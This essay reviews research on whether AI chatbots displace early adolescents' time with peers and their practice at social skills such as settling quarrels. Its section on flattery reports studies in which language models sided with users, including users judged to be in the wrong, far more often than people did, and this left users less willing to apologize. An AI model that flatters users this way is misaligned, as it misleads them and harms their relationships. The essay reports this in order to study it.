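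*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) found signs of help and harm in the same group. Hu surveyed 1,200 Chinese students three times in one semester. They were 19 on average, and all had recently used a chatbot. Hu measured how supported they felt by the chatbot, how lonely they were, and their social interaction anxiety, which is discomfort and fear when dealing with others.

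Students who felt more supported by a chatbot in the middle of the semester were less lonely at its end, by about 0.9 points on a scale from 8 to 32 for each standard deviation of support. The link was weaker and not statistically significant over the first half of the semester. In both halves, students who felt more supported also became more anxious around people, and the more anxious students became lonelier, so support was also indirectly linked to more loneliness.

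The direct link was the larger of the two, but it depended on how much support students had from family and friends. Among students with strong support, those who felt supported by a chatbot ended up less lonely. Among students with weak support, who most needed something to make up for it, feeling supported by a chatbot made no significant difference to loneliness.

Hu notes that the study did not measure whether students saw less of other people, so the rise in anxiety is not evidence of displacement. Socially anxious students may simply prefer a partner who cannot judge them. The sample was also unusual, since about 70 percent of the students screened positive for at least moderate depression at the start.

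### Studies that measured time with people

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured time with other people directly. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to fictional characters and other invented personas, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The pattern was similar for users who treated chatbots as companions and for those who confided in them.

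The paper describes this as support for displacement. But the study measured in-person time only in its second survey, at the same time as the chatbot use it was compared with. On this question, the year-long study is therefore no better than a single survey, and it can't rule out that people who already saw few others became the heaviest users. The link was also modest. People whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense spent, on average, about 0.17 standard deviations less time with people.

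Experiments avoid the bias that arises when people choose for themselves whether to use a chatbot, and so far they have found little sign that chatbots replace time with other people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion or to play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. People who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their interactions with others, but that comparison was not randomized. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

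*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, with 981 people over four weeks, that measured socializing with real people, among other outcomes. The researchers varied whether participants typed or spoke to the chatbot, and whether the conversations were personal. Neither made a significant difference. But all the participants used a chatbot, so the trial could show only whether some kinds of use reduce socializing more than others.

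PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* covers a study in which students who used the companion chatbot Replika were less lonely and less socially anxious than a comparison group after one, three and five months. They were also more confident in social situations. Hu's results would suggest higher anxiety instead. The results may differ because Hu followed students who used chatbots as they liked, while the Replika users took part in an organized program.

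There is also some experimental evidence that chatbots can encourage people to talk to each other. For *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Difficult Conversations* (2026), Maheshka, Folk and Dunn asked participants to think of a tough conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with a chatbot, and the other half used a chatbot for something unrelated. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Dunn thinks the main benefit was working out how to begin. A 12-year-old who doesn't know how to start an apology might benefit in the same way, but the researchers asked participants to prepare for a conversation, and few children open a chatbot planning to do that.

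A search found no study that measured how much time children aged 10 to 14 spent with peers before and after they started using chatbots, and no experiment in that age group that tested whether chatbots replace that time. The closest figures come from survey data on older teenagers, only a few percent of whom said they spend more time with AI companions than with friends.

### Whether the minutes are enough

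Chatbots cannot displace much time with friends if children spend very little time using them. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) measured use from device records instead of children's memories. The records came from Aura, an app parents use to monitor their children's devices, and covered 6,488 children aged 4 to 17 between September 2024 and April 2025. The table shows how many minutes a day children who used AI apps spent on them, in the two age groups that cover early adolescence.

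| Minutes a day in AI apps, users only | Ages 10–12 | Ages 13–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Three-quarters of users spent no more than | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Average | 2.50 | 2.45 |
| Heaviest user, on weekend days | 172 | 286 |

The median user aged 13 or 14 spent about ten seconds a day in these apps, or roughly an hour a year. The average is much higher because a few children used them a great deal. One child in that group averaged nearly five hours a day on weekends, which could easily take up time otherwise spent with friends.

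Users of AI apps averaged about 2.5 minutes a day, so at most 6 percent of them can have spent 40 minutes or more. Only 42 percent of the 13- and 14-year-olds used AI apps, so at most 2.6 percent of the whole age group spent that long, which is fewer than one child in a class of 25. For ages 10 to 12, the limit is about 1.3 percent.

The records show less use than Prinstein's count would suggest. If 12 percent of 13- and 14-year-olds prefer chatbots to their peers, and they are exactly the heaviest users of AI apps, the lightest user among them would still have spent less than a minute a day in the apps. At ages 10 to 12, the same child would have spent less than ten seconds a day. So either many children who prefer chatbots hardly use them, or children in 2026 use them far more than these records show.

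The records are probably too low. They leave out chatbots that children open in a web browser or speak to aloud, and they mostly capture time spent typing. The families had bought a product to supervise their children, and that supervision may reduce use. The data also end almost a year and a half before Prinstein's remark, and chatbots spread in that time. Hu's students reported an average of 38.5 minutes a day in 2026, though they were much older, all of them used chatbots, and people often misjudge how long they spend on their devices.

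Even heavy use may displace something other than time with friends. Some of the recorded minutes fell between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m., when chatbots more likely displace sleep. Children spent 1.5 minutes in AI apps for every 100 in social apps, and those who used one kind more tended to use the other more too. If children were simply swapping messages with friends for messages with a chatbot, one would expect those who used AI apps more to use social apps less. But some children are on their phones more than others, which could hide a swap, and time in a social app may be spent watching videos from strangers.

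Prinstein could also reply that minutes are the wrong measure. Two friends may need only five minutes to make up after a quarrel, so a child who takes the quarrel to a chatbot instead can miss the practice without losing much time with the friend. A record of app use or a survey about hours with friends would show almost nothing. In this version of premise 2, the chatbot displaces particular occasions for practice, which nobody has counted. This version also fits Prinstein's warning about children who retreat to a chatbot after an ordinary setback better than his line about the lost hour does.

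### From compensation to displacement

Prinstein's argument doesn't require chatbots to pull popular children away from their friends, because a lonely child can begin with compensation and end with displacement. For example, a boy who moves to a new school in sixth grade might have nobody to eat lunch with. In September he talks to a chatbot in the evenings, which takes no time away from peers. In October a classmate invites him over on Saturday. He is nervous and the chatbot is easier, so he makes an excuse, and the classmate doesn't ask again.

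From that Saturday on, the chatbot is displacing peers, even though the boy's time with other children has stayed close to zero since September. He has lost the increase that would have come if he had said yes. A researcher who tracked his hours with peers would see no change and wrongly conclude that the chatbot was pure compensation. To detect the loss, the researcher would have to compare him with boys who were just as lonely in September and had no chatbot.

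Several findings fit parts of this story. When Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question, they found that loneliness led to chatbot use and chatbot use led to more loneliness. Zhang and colleagues found that people who used Character.AI more intensively at the start used it more for companionship a year later, and that those who started out using it for companionship later used it more intensively. In Hu's study, the students who felt supported by a chatbot became more anxious around people, which might make it harder for them to accept invitations. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes related research in which people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being.

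The boy would also have had more to gain from the classmate. In an experiment that the Association for Psychological Science describes, Dunn and her colleagues randomly assigned university students to talk to a supportive chatbot, talk to another student chosen at random, or write in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving but shouldn't replace a meal.

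But researchers have observed the parts of this loop separately, in different people, almost all of them older than 14. Huang and colleagues found no harmful effect of AI dependence on younger adolescents' mental health, though they studied older technology over only about half a year. Many people also leave the loop on their own. Of the 439 people Zhang and colleagues reached again, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. The chatbot might also have helped the boy accept if he had asked it what to say to the classmate.

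Distressed early adolescents do turn to AI for company, but it is unknown whether they then see less of their peers than they otherwise would. Maheux, who counts displacement among the risks of chatbots, has called for longitudinal research on whether the difficulties or the AI use comes first, Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) reported. Until such studies exist, premise 2 is plausible for the few children who use chatbots heavily and have little other company, but there is no good evidence that it holds for two to four children in every classroom.

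## What early adolescents learn from one another

If a chatbot does replace some of a child's time with peers, what the child loses depends on whether early adolescents learn social skills from one another (premise 3). There is good evidence that children get better at settling conflicts as they grow up, but weaker evidence that they improve by practicing with each other.

### A quarrel over a group chat

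Two 12-year-olds have no authority over each other, and either can end the friendship. Laursen and Hafen (2009) explain in *Future Directions in the Study of Close Relationships* that a parent can end an argument by giving an order, but equals have to negotiate, so each has to put a position into words and defend it. Because either friend can leave, both have a reason to make that effort.

Suppose Nora and Jess have been friends since fourth grade. In a group chat with four classmates, Nora jokes about how Jess sang at an audition. The others post laughing emojis, and Jess calls Nora a show-off and leaves the chat.

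1. At lunch the next day, Jess sits at another table and doesn't look up. Nora sees that she is hurt and not just busy (reading cues).
2. Nora is angry about the insult. She types a nasty message to Jess, then deletes it (controlling her temper).
3. She thinks about how the joke looked to Jess, who was nervous about the audition and then had four people laughing at her (taking another person's perspective).
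4. She waits until the two of them are alone at the bus stop (choosing the moment).
5. She says she is sorry that Jess got upset. Jess answers that this isn't an apology. Nora wants to walk off, but she stays and apologizes for the joke itself (bearing disagreement and trying again).
6. Jess says that she doesn't want jokes about her singing in front of other people (setting a boundary). She admits that her insult was mean, and they agree that Nora will tell the others the joke was unfair (negotiating).
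7. Jess rejoins the chat. The girls are careful with each other for a week or two, and then Jess tells Nora a secret again (forgiving and rebuilding trust).

Much of the learning probably happens at the bus stop, when Nora apologizes to Jess. Jess's answer shows Nora at once that her first apology has failed, and why, while she can still try a better one.

Adolescents describe similar skills themselves. In *I take a deep breath first* (2025), young people from poor parts of Bogotá named five ways they handle conflicts, all of which Nora and Jess use: saying what they feel and think, negotiating, picking the right moment to talk, asking for or granting forgiveness, and setting boundaries.

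Nora makes this effort because she could lose Jess. If she had insulted her brother instead, he would still have been at dinner that evening. Maccoby (1996), in *Peer Conflict and Intrafamily Conflict*, argued that children have to, and do, work harder to moderate conflict with close friends than with family. An eighth grader quoted in *The Sense of School Belonging and Implementation of a Prevention Program* (2013) said that he tries to solve the problem "because I don't wanna lose my friend".

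### Piaget and Sullivan

The idea that equals teach each other something adults cannot goes back to the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), he distinguished two kinds of respect. A young child feels unilateral respect for an adult, and considers a rule right because the adult laid it down. Mutual respect develops between equals. A child who hears a rule from another child can ask why anyone should follow it, so the rule has to suit them both.

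Piaget concluded that authority alone cannot produce a sense of justice, because justice depends on free consent. Children have to discover a balance between their own claims and other people's. He thought they dimly feel this balance "on the occasion of every quarrel and every peace-making", but need years of educating one another to grasp it fully.

Piaget and his collaborators questioned children about the rules of marbles and about stories in which fairness conflicted with obedience or punishment. Until age 7 or 8, children mostly said that whatever adults prescribed was fair. From about 8 to 11, they put equality above authority. At around 11 or 12, they began to consider circumstances, for instance by favoring younger children. Some also moved beyond simple retaliation. One 10-year-old boy preferred forgiveness because "there is no end" to revenge.

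These ages fit Piaget's theory, but children also get better at reasoning between 6 and 12, which might change their answers regardless of who they play with. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare children of the same age who had many playmates with those who had few. Piaget's ages also suggest that children do much of this learning in elementary school. By middle school, most already understand equal treatment and are learning when to make exceptions to it.

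In a theory published in 1953, the American psychiatrist Harry Stack Sullivan proposed that new social needs appear at successive ages. Toddlers begin to want company, and just before adolescence children begin to want intimacy, which they first find with a close friend of the same sex, or "chum". Sullivan thought that chums confirm each other's worth. For example, a boy who admits that he is afraid of the dark, and learns that his chum is too, finds out that he is less strange than he had thought.

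The two theories have different implications for a child who has one good friend but belongs to no larger group. For Sullivan, this child has what matters most at that age. The children Piaget studied developed much of their sense of fairness in groups that made and enforced their own rules, and a pair of friends gets less practice at that.

### Acceptance, friendship and popularity

Peer acceptance, meaning how much the group likes a child, is separate from friendship. Children can be well liked without having a close friend, or have a close friend even though most classmates dislike them. Popularity in the sense of status is also separate from acceptance, since classmates may copy a girl's clothes and laugh at her jokes without liking her much.

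These relations give practice in different skills. To be accepted, a child has to share, take turns and join a game without spoiling it. In close friendships, according to *Growing Up in Times of COVID-19* (2021), adolescents learn to keep promises, solve conflicts and disclose secrets. A child with high status practices leading. But if classmates give in to her out of fear, she may seldom get the honest reaction that Nora got from Jess when she treats someone badly.

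Some evidence suggests that close friendship in particular matters for social skills. In an early test of Sullivan's theory, children with friends were more likely than children without friends to be highly altruistic and good at taking another person's perspective. Popularity with classmates made no significant difference. Causation could run either way, because considerate children also find it easier to make friends.

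Peer acceptance may matter more for children's mental health than close friendship. Klima and Repetti (2008) studied both and found that children whose peers accepted them less had more symptoms of distress, more behavior problems and lower self-worth two years later. Children's earlier adjustment did not predict their later acceptance, so the problems do not seem to have caused the low acceptance.

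Close friendship showed the opposite pattern. Children without a supportive close friend were no worse off two years later, but children who were depressed or had low self-esteem later had less support from close friends. So some children who talk to a chatbot and have no close friend may have been unhappy before they were without one.

The psychologist Cynthia Erdley considers friendship more important. She told UMaine Today that there is "a huge difference between zero and one" friend, while having three or five seems to do no more good than having one. Klima and Repetti measured how supportive a close friendship was, not how many friends a child had, so both could be right. But neither finding is about social skills, and a cheerful child can still be bad at apologizing.

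Prinstein's phrase "prefer chatbots to their peers" covers children who would lose practice at different social skills. A boy who has one close friend but would rather talk to a chatbot than join the rest of the class still practices confiding in someone and making up after a fight, but he misses practice at joining a group. A well-liked girl who confides only in a chatbot gets plenty of practice with groups and little with close friendship.

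### How children settle conflicts as they get older

A 2001 meta-analysis by Brett Laursen, Betsy Finkelstein and Nancy Betts compared how peers of different ages resolve conflicts. According to the summary of it in *The dimensionality of the Conflict Resolution Styles Inventory across age and relationships* (Trifan, Meeus and Branje, 2024), children use less coercion, such as threats and insults, as they get older. By late adolescence they more often negotiate or disengage, for instance by dropping the subject.

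*Age and Gender Differences in Peer Conflict* (2006) reports a similar difference. Researchers interviewed 120 pupils in grades 4 and 8 and gave them three imaginary conflicts to respond to. The eighth graders favored more cooperative strategies, and the fourth graders more aggressive ones. *Conflicts and their management in early childhood and adolescence* (Tamm, 2015) cites research in which cooperative strategies became still more common between early and middle adolescence.

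Hypothetical conflicts are easier to handle than real ones, so a 13-year-old who tells an interviewer that she would talk things over may still send the nasty message when she is angry. A 1994 review by Laursen and W. Andrew Collins also found no dramatic changes in conflict with age during adolescence. Conflict varied more consistently with whom adolescents were arguing with and where. That review dealt with changes within adolescence, whereas the 2001 analysis also compared adolescents with younger children, so the largest improvement may come before or around the start of middle school.

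None of this shows that peers cause the improvement. Trifan and colleagues point out that compromise requires empathy and perspective-taking, which develop as children's thinking matures. A girl might therefore negotiate better at 14 than at 10 even if she had spent little time with other children in between.

Laursen and Hafen describe more direct evidence from an experiment with preteens, in which constructive conflicts between friends were associated with better problem-solving, especially on hard problems. But the tasks tested reasoning, and getting better at that is not the same as learning to repair a friendship. In other studies, children who had more conflict with siblings and friends were more sensitive to others' feelings. Researchers measured both at the same time, so perhaps sensitive children notice more disagreements.

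How children argue matters too. Laursen and Hafen call a conflict constructive if the two sides stay fairly calm, negotiate and reach an outcome acceptable to both. In a coercive conflict, they get angry and one side forces the other to give in. Other conflicts end unresolved because one or both children withdraw. Laursen and Hafen found no evidence that coercive conflicts do any good. If Nora had sent her nasty message and Jess had sent one back, they might have learned only how to hurt each other.

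The quality of the friendship also matters. Laursen and Hafen cite a study of adolescents' conflicts with parents and friends that measured school grades, withdrawal and delinquency. In good relationships, adolescents with an average amount of conflict did at least as well as those with none, while those with more than average did worse. In poor relationships, each additional conflict was associated with worse results.

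This partly supports Prinstein's view that children grow by getting through minor disagreements. But Laursen and Hafen also suggest that a few constructive conflicts may bring most of the benefit. If so, a child who sees her friends somewhat less may lose little, as long as she still has a handful of quarrels a year and settles them well. They present this as a hypothesis, and nobody knows how many such quarrels a 12-year-old needs.

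### Whether early adolescence is a sensitive period

According to *Towards a youth mental health paradigm* (2023), the brain's reward circuits are particularly sensitive to peer influence in adolescence, and peers' opinions affect self-image more than at other stages of life. Nora would probably have cared less about an empty seat at lunch when she was 7. Caring more gives her a stronger reason to learn from a quarrel, but it does not show that she learns more from it than she would at 17.

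A sensitive period is a stage of development when a given kind of experience has more effect than it does earlier or later. Researchers look for one by comparing people who had or lacked the same experience at different ages. *Mechanisms of learning and plasticity in childhood and adolescence* (2020) describes such a comparison between people born blind and people who lost their sight as adults. In both groups, brain areas that normally process vision responded to spoken sentences. The response was much larger in people born blind, and only their response depended on how complex the grammar was.

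Researchers cannot keep some children away from their peers at 12 and others at 17, so they rely on animal experiments. Amy Orben, Livia Tomova and Sarah-Jayne Blakemore drew heavily on such experiments in a 2020 review of social deprivation in adolescence, written during pandemic lockdowns that kept young people apart. *Psychosis spectrum illnesses as disorders of prefrontal critical period plasticity* describes rodents that were isolated for two weeks in their youth. As adults, they were abnormally sociable or unsociable, and certain neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, failed to activate. The paper concludes that rodent research shows "unequivocally" that adolescence is a sensitive period for social behavior.

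In such experiments, researchers decide which animals to isolate, so they can tell whether isolation causes the change. They can also put the animals back with others to see whether the change lasts, and isolate some animals later in life to see whether age matters.

The rodent experiments make it plausible that extreme isolation in adolescence does lasting harm, but they provide little evidence about a child who has somewhat less contact than usual. An isolated rodent has no company at all, and two weeks is a large part of its adolescence. A girl who talks to a chatbot every evening still goes to school, where she spends 1,080 hours a year among other children, at six hours a day for 180 days. Much of that is lesson time, but *The social brain in the classroom* notes that classrooms are also full of feedback, facial expressions and other social signals. Nor can experiments on rodents show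 whether a child has missed learning how to apologize.

The lockdowns were closer to the situation that worries Prinstein. *Growing Up in Times of COVID-19* reports on 178 Dutch adolescents, about 14 years old on average, whose in-person time with friends during weekdays fell sharply from eight hours before the lockdown. But most adolescents in lockdown still had their families and could message their friends, while school, sport and daily routines all changed at once. If their social skills suffered, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible.

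Human evidence is stronger for deprivation much earlier in life. *The effects of early life adversity on children's mental health* (2022) describes a project in Bucharest that randomly assigned some children to leave institutions for family care. Those children later had fewer psychiatric symptoms than the children who stayed. In a separate study, Romanian children adopted in England before the age of six months had about as few symptoms as children who had never been deprived, while those adopted later had more problems. But these children had lacked caregivers in infancy, which is very different from having few friends at 12.

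*The connecting brain in context* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of plasticity. In experience-expectant plasticity, the brain is primed for a certain kind of input, such as other people's reactions. In experience-dependent plasticity, particular experiences reshape it. An adolescent's brain might be primed for contact with peers in general, while a person can learn the best way to apologize after a joke in a group chat at 12 or at 20. Evidence of experience-expectant plasticity would not show that skills like this must be learned by a certain age.

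Early adolescents may also do a lot of social learning for reasons that have little to do with the brain. Brown and Larson (2009) point out that changing schools substantially affects peer relations. A child who moves from one elementary classroom to a large middle school, with different classmates in every lesson, has to make new friends and deal with more strangers. She learns a great deal at 11 partly because she has so many chances to, and changing schools again later would give her more.

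The evidence that early adolescents learn a lot from one another is so far clearer than the evidence that these years are a sensitive period. *Towards a youth mental health paradigm* describes a sensitive period for understanding other people only as a "possibility", and Laursen and Hafen write that remarkably little is known about how the effects of conflict differ with age. Premise 3 can be true with or without a sensitive period, since children can learn a lot at an age without losing the ability to learn it later, but the premise that the loss is permanent needs more support.

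### What parents, siblings and teachers can teach

Losing time with peers matters partly because parents offer a different kind of practice. *Development During Middle Childhood* cites observations from the 1950s in which children mostly appealed or submitted to adults, and adults mostly controlled or cared for children. Toward each other, children were mainly sociable and assertive. A child who argues with her father is usually asking for permission, and he can refuse.

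Laursen and Hafen discuss research in which children's thinking advanced more after conflict with peers than after conflict with parents. The difference was largely due to how often the two sides explained and justified their views. A father who asks his daughter for reasons, and sometimes changes his mind, may therefore teach her much of what a friend would. Piaget agreed that adults have an enormous influence when they treat children as partners, though he thought most adults rarely did.

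Children also carry habits, good and bad, from home to school. Tamm describes longitudinal studies in which mothers' and siblings' behavior in conflicts influenced how young children later handled conflicts with peers. By late adolescence, support and conflict carry over from relationships with parents to friendships as much as the reverse. *Learning from the past* (2025) examines whether children whose parents settle conflicts aggressively later do the same with their own partners.

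Siblings are closer to equals and have plenty to argue about. Kramer, Perozynski and Chung (1999) discuss the view that parents who step into these quarrels can make coercion less likely and help children understand each other, but note that few studies have looked at children past preschool age. Siblings also can't leave the relationship as friends can, so a boy who always wins arguments with his younger sister by shouting may not learn that he could lose a friend that way.

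Schools can teach some of these skills directly. Some pupils at three schools that used the Lions Quest program described learning to calm down, compromise and apologize, although others said they would react as before. The EPPI-Centre's 2006 review, *Conflict resolution*, describes three related studies of conflict training built into high school lessons. Students who took the training knew many more steps of a negotiation procedure than those who did not. Knowing the steps would have helped Nora plan her apology, but she would still have had to stay at the bus stop after Jess rejected it.

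Several kinds of people can teach a child to take turns, explain herself and say sorry. Keeping a friend who is free to leave, or joining a group that has not invited her, is harder to learn at home, so peers are difficult to replace in teaching those skills.

### Bullying, rejection and bad influence

Time with peers can also teach the wrong things, or nothing useful. Friends can learn from a quarrel because they are equals and either can walk away. A bully, however, is stronger or has more allies, and the victim cannot walk away because both have to come to school. She may learn to keep quiet and stay out of sight, which is sensible in the circumstances but poor preparation for friendship.

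Rejection can make a child's social skills worse. Tamm describes a cycle in which aggressive children tend to assume that others mean them harm, so they respond with aggression. Their classmates reject them, which can make them more aggressive. A boy in this cycle might mistake an accidental shove in the corridor for an attack and hit back, giving his classmates another reason to avoid him. He needs practice more than most children do, but gets little with anyone patient. Laursen and Hafen describe how children with poor social skills can also end up among delinquent peers.

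Even well-liked children pick up bad habits from friends. *Towards a youth mental health paradigm* links adolescents' sensitivity to peers with taking more risks when others are present. Peers can also reward unkindness. Four classmates laughed at Nora's joke, and if Jess had said nothing, Nora would have learned that making fun of a friend gets laughs.

What a child loses in the hour Prinstein describes therefore depends on what the time with peers would have been like. Some lonely children would have spent it with classmates who ignore or torment them, and they may miss very little practice by talking to a chatbot instead. But a bullied girl who also turns down the one classmate who is kind to her loses someone to learn with, and perhaps some protection. Erdley notes that children without friends are more likely to be bullied, and that having even one friend lowers the risk that bullying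 will leave a child depressed or anxious.

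## What a chatbot can and cannot teach about getting along

According to Premise 4, children don't learn social skills from chatbots because chatbots agree too readily and ask for nothing in return. A company could fix the first problem by designing its chatbot to agree less readily. The second is harder to fix, because even if a chatbot asked for a favor, a child who did it wouldn't be helping anyone.

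Suppose Nora had opened a chatbot on the evening after Jess called her a show-off. It might have told her that Jess was oversensitive, and she might never have gone to the bus stop. Or it might have asked her how the joke looked to a girl nervous about an audition, and she might have gone there with a better apology. She would still have had to find out from Jess whether it was good enough.

### How a chatbot differs from a friend

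| | A friend aged 12 | Chatbots today | Could design change this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagrees | Often | Too seldom, at least in models from 2025 | Yes |
| Has needs of its own | Wants a turn, a favor or some company | None that a child has to meet | It could only act as if it had them |
| Takes offense | Sometimes when the child meant none | Rarely | It could only act offended |
| Remembers | Yes, grudges included | Some do, but users can often erase the memory | Yes |
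| Can leave | Yes, because of how the child behaves | Mostly when the company withdraws it | In part: it could end a chat, but the child could open another |
| Belongs to the child's group | Usually | No | No |

According to Robb and Mann, the companion chatbot Replika already remembers earlier conversations, and Nomi's long-term memory creates the illusion of a deepening relationship. But a child who regrets what she told a chatbot can usually delete it or start again, while Nora can't make Jess forget the joke.

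Chatbots sometimes disappear. Character.AI banned open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, after lawsuits that linked it to suicides. In *Adolescence, AI, and the Future of Authentic Human Connection*, a March 2026 panel discussion from the Center for the Developing Adolescent, the psychologist Nick Allen recalled that when OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model, some users wrote online that they had lost their best friend. Such a loss can hurt, but no apology could have prevented it, whereas Jess left the group chat and later came back because of things Nora did.

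A chatbot can be useful because it is outside the friend group. In The 74's *Young people turn to AI to be ‘their real, unfiltered selves’*, a young woman explains that she asked AI about a huge fight with her best friend because she didn't want anyone else to take sides. An example from Alison Lee, a researcher at the Rithm Project, a nonprofit that studies human connection, supports her concern. Lee described a high school student whose friends fell silent in their group chat after an argument and had started another chat without her.

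Confiding in a classmate is therefore risky, and a child has to learn when to take the risk. Elle Liemandt, a 17-year-old who built a chatbot for relationship advice, told the panel's host in a separate interview that opening up to an AI doesn't teach anyone to open up to a person, who may think differently of them afterwards.

*Artificial Intelligence Connectedness*, a theoretical paper, argues that the risk to development comes from how adolescents use chatbots and how companies design them, rather than from AI itself. The argument is convincing for learning to handle disagreement but less so for learning give-and-take, because a chatbot has no needs of its own. A company could build a chatbot that haggles over which game to play, but a child who gave in would not be giving anything up for someone else.

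Still, practice can teach something even when nothing depends on it. An actor can learn her lines alone, but not what to do when another actor forgets his. Similarly, a chatbot could play Jess and tell Nora that her first apology isn't really an apology. But its version of Jess would be based entirely on Nora's account, and Nora might have left out how hard the others laughed.

### What flattery does to a quarrel

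The best evidence on sycophancy in personal conflicts comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 of the language models that power chatbots side with their users. Four of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the other seven, which anyone can download, came from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. Across 11,587 questions and statements, the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did.

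In one test, Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models' answers supported the poster in 51 percent of cases.

Comparing chatbots with Reddit users may overstate the difference between a chatbot and a friend. Reddit users are strangers with no reason to please the person posting, whereas a 12-year-old's best friend may well tell her that everyone else is being unfair. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, are also dated, and newer ones may flatter users more or less.

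The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults to see how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be wrong. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot set up either to endorse their actions or not.

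Participants then rated how strongly they felt they were in the right, and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation or change their behavior. The table shows the difference in ratings between those who were flattered and those who weren't, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
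| Imagined dispute, reply labeled as from a person or from AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect was smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about them. Even then, one conversation with a flattering chatbot left people about 25 percent more convinced that they were right and 10 percent less willing to make amends than one with a disapproving chatbot. In letters to the other person in the dispute, three-quarters of the participants who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received flattery.

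The flattering replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to discuss that person's point of view, which Nora had to consider before she could apologize properly. Yet participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher, and in the two experiments with a reported percentage, they were 13 percent more likely to want to use the same source again. A child who picks the chatbot she likes best may therefore get the one that teaches her the least about getting along with others.

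Flattery affected people's judgment in the same way regardless of the reply's tone or supposed source. Participants trusted a reply less if they thought it came from AI, but it influenced them just as much. A flattering friend might therefore do the same harm as a flattering chatbot. If so, talking to peers protects children because some peers disagree with them, including the friend they have hurt.

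The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. So it is unclear how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them more willing to apologize. If criticism caused part of the difference, then a chatbot moved people toward repairing a relationship, contrary to the assumption in premise 4 that it can't.

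The participants were 38 years old on average, and what they said they were willing to do may differ from what they did. Lee, one of the researchers, told Education Week that the implications could be even more critical for children and teenagers (Sparks, 2026, *AI Chatbots Tend Toward Flattery. Why That's Bad for Students*). Her view has some indirect support. In the second experiment, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought its source was objective. In the 2025 survey by Robb and Mann, 27 percent of those aged 13 and 14 trusted advice from AI companions, compared with 20 percent of those aged 15 to 17. But trusting advice differs from thinking it objective, and a 12-year-old whose friends are angry with her may get so much disagreement at school that one agreeable chatbot makes little difference.

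Jennifer Watters, a third-grade teacher in New York quoted by Sparks, noticed something similar in much younger children. She said that pupils who used chatbots for emotional support became less willing to solve problems among themselves. That is one teacher's impression, and the pupils who turned to chatbots may have been those who already got along badly.

### A friendly chatbot can still give good advice

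A chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic. For *I am here for you*, the psychologists Pilyoung Kim, Yun Xie and Sujin Yang varied how friendly a chatbot was while keeping its advice much the same. They preregistered the experiment, recording their plan in advance.

Researchers recruited 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. Every child and parent read two short conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. In one, the chatbot talked like a friend, saying that it cared, was proud of the student and was "always here to listen". In the other, it was kind but pointed out that AI has no feelings, and it talked about what many students experience. In both, the chatbot encouraged the student to speak to the group again, and the student ended the conversation planning to try.

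Of the 253 children who expressed a view on which chatbot they would rather use, 67 percent chose the friend-like one, 14 percent chose the one that stressed it was not human, and 19 percent liked both equally. Another 27 children wanted neither. Parents also leaned toward the friend-like chatbot, but less strongly, with 53 percent choosing it and 29 percent choosing the other.

The children felt closer to the friend-like chatbot, rating it 3.6 out of 5 for emotional closeness, compared with 2.8 for the other chatbot. They also found it more human and more trustworthy. They rated it slightly more helpful too, but that difference could be due to chance.

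Children who preferred the friend-like chatbot were somewhat more troubled. The next table shows the main differences. On these scales, the average American child scores about 50 and most score between 40 and 60.

| | Preferred friend-like | Preferred the other | Did they differ reliably? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of family relationships | 46.6 | 51.9 | Yes |
| Stress | 55.8 | 51.6 | Yes |
| Anxiety | 51.3 | 44.9 | Yes |

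Children who preferred the friend-like chatbot also had worse relationships with peers, by about 4 points, than those who liked both chatbots equally, but they did not differ reliably from children who preferred the one that stressed it was not human. The researchers found no clear difference in depression. Children who chose the friend-like chatbot reported more social isolation, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. So the evidence that anxious children and those with difficult families like such a chatbot is stronger than the evidence that lonely children do.

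The children read two conversations and chose between the chatbots without talking to either, so their choices don't show that they would prefer one to a classmate. The study also measured their troubles only once, so it can't show whether those troubles came before the chatbot use. Anxious children may want more warmth, or some may have become anxious while using chatbots heavily, since 94 percent had used one before.

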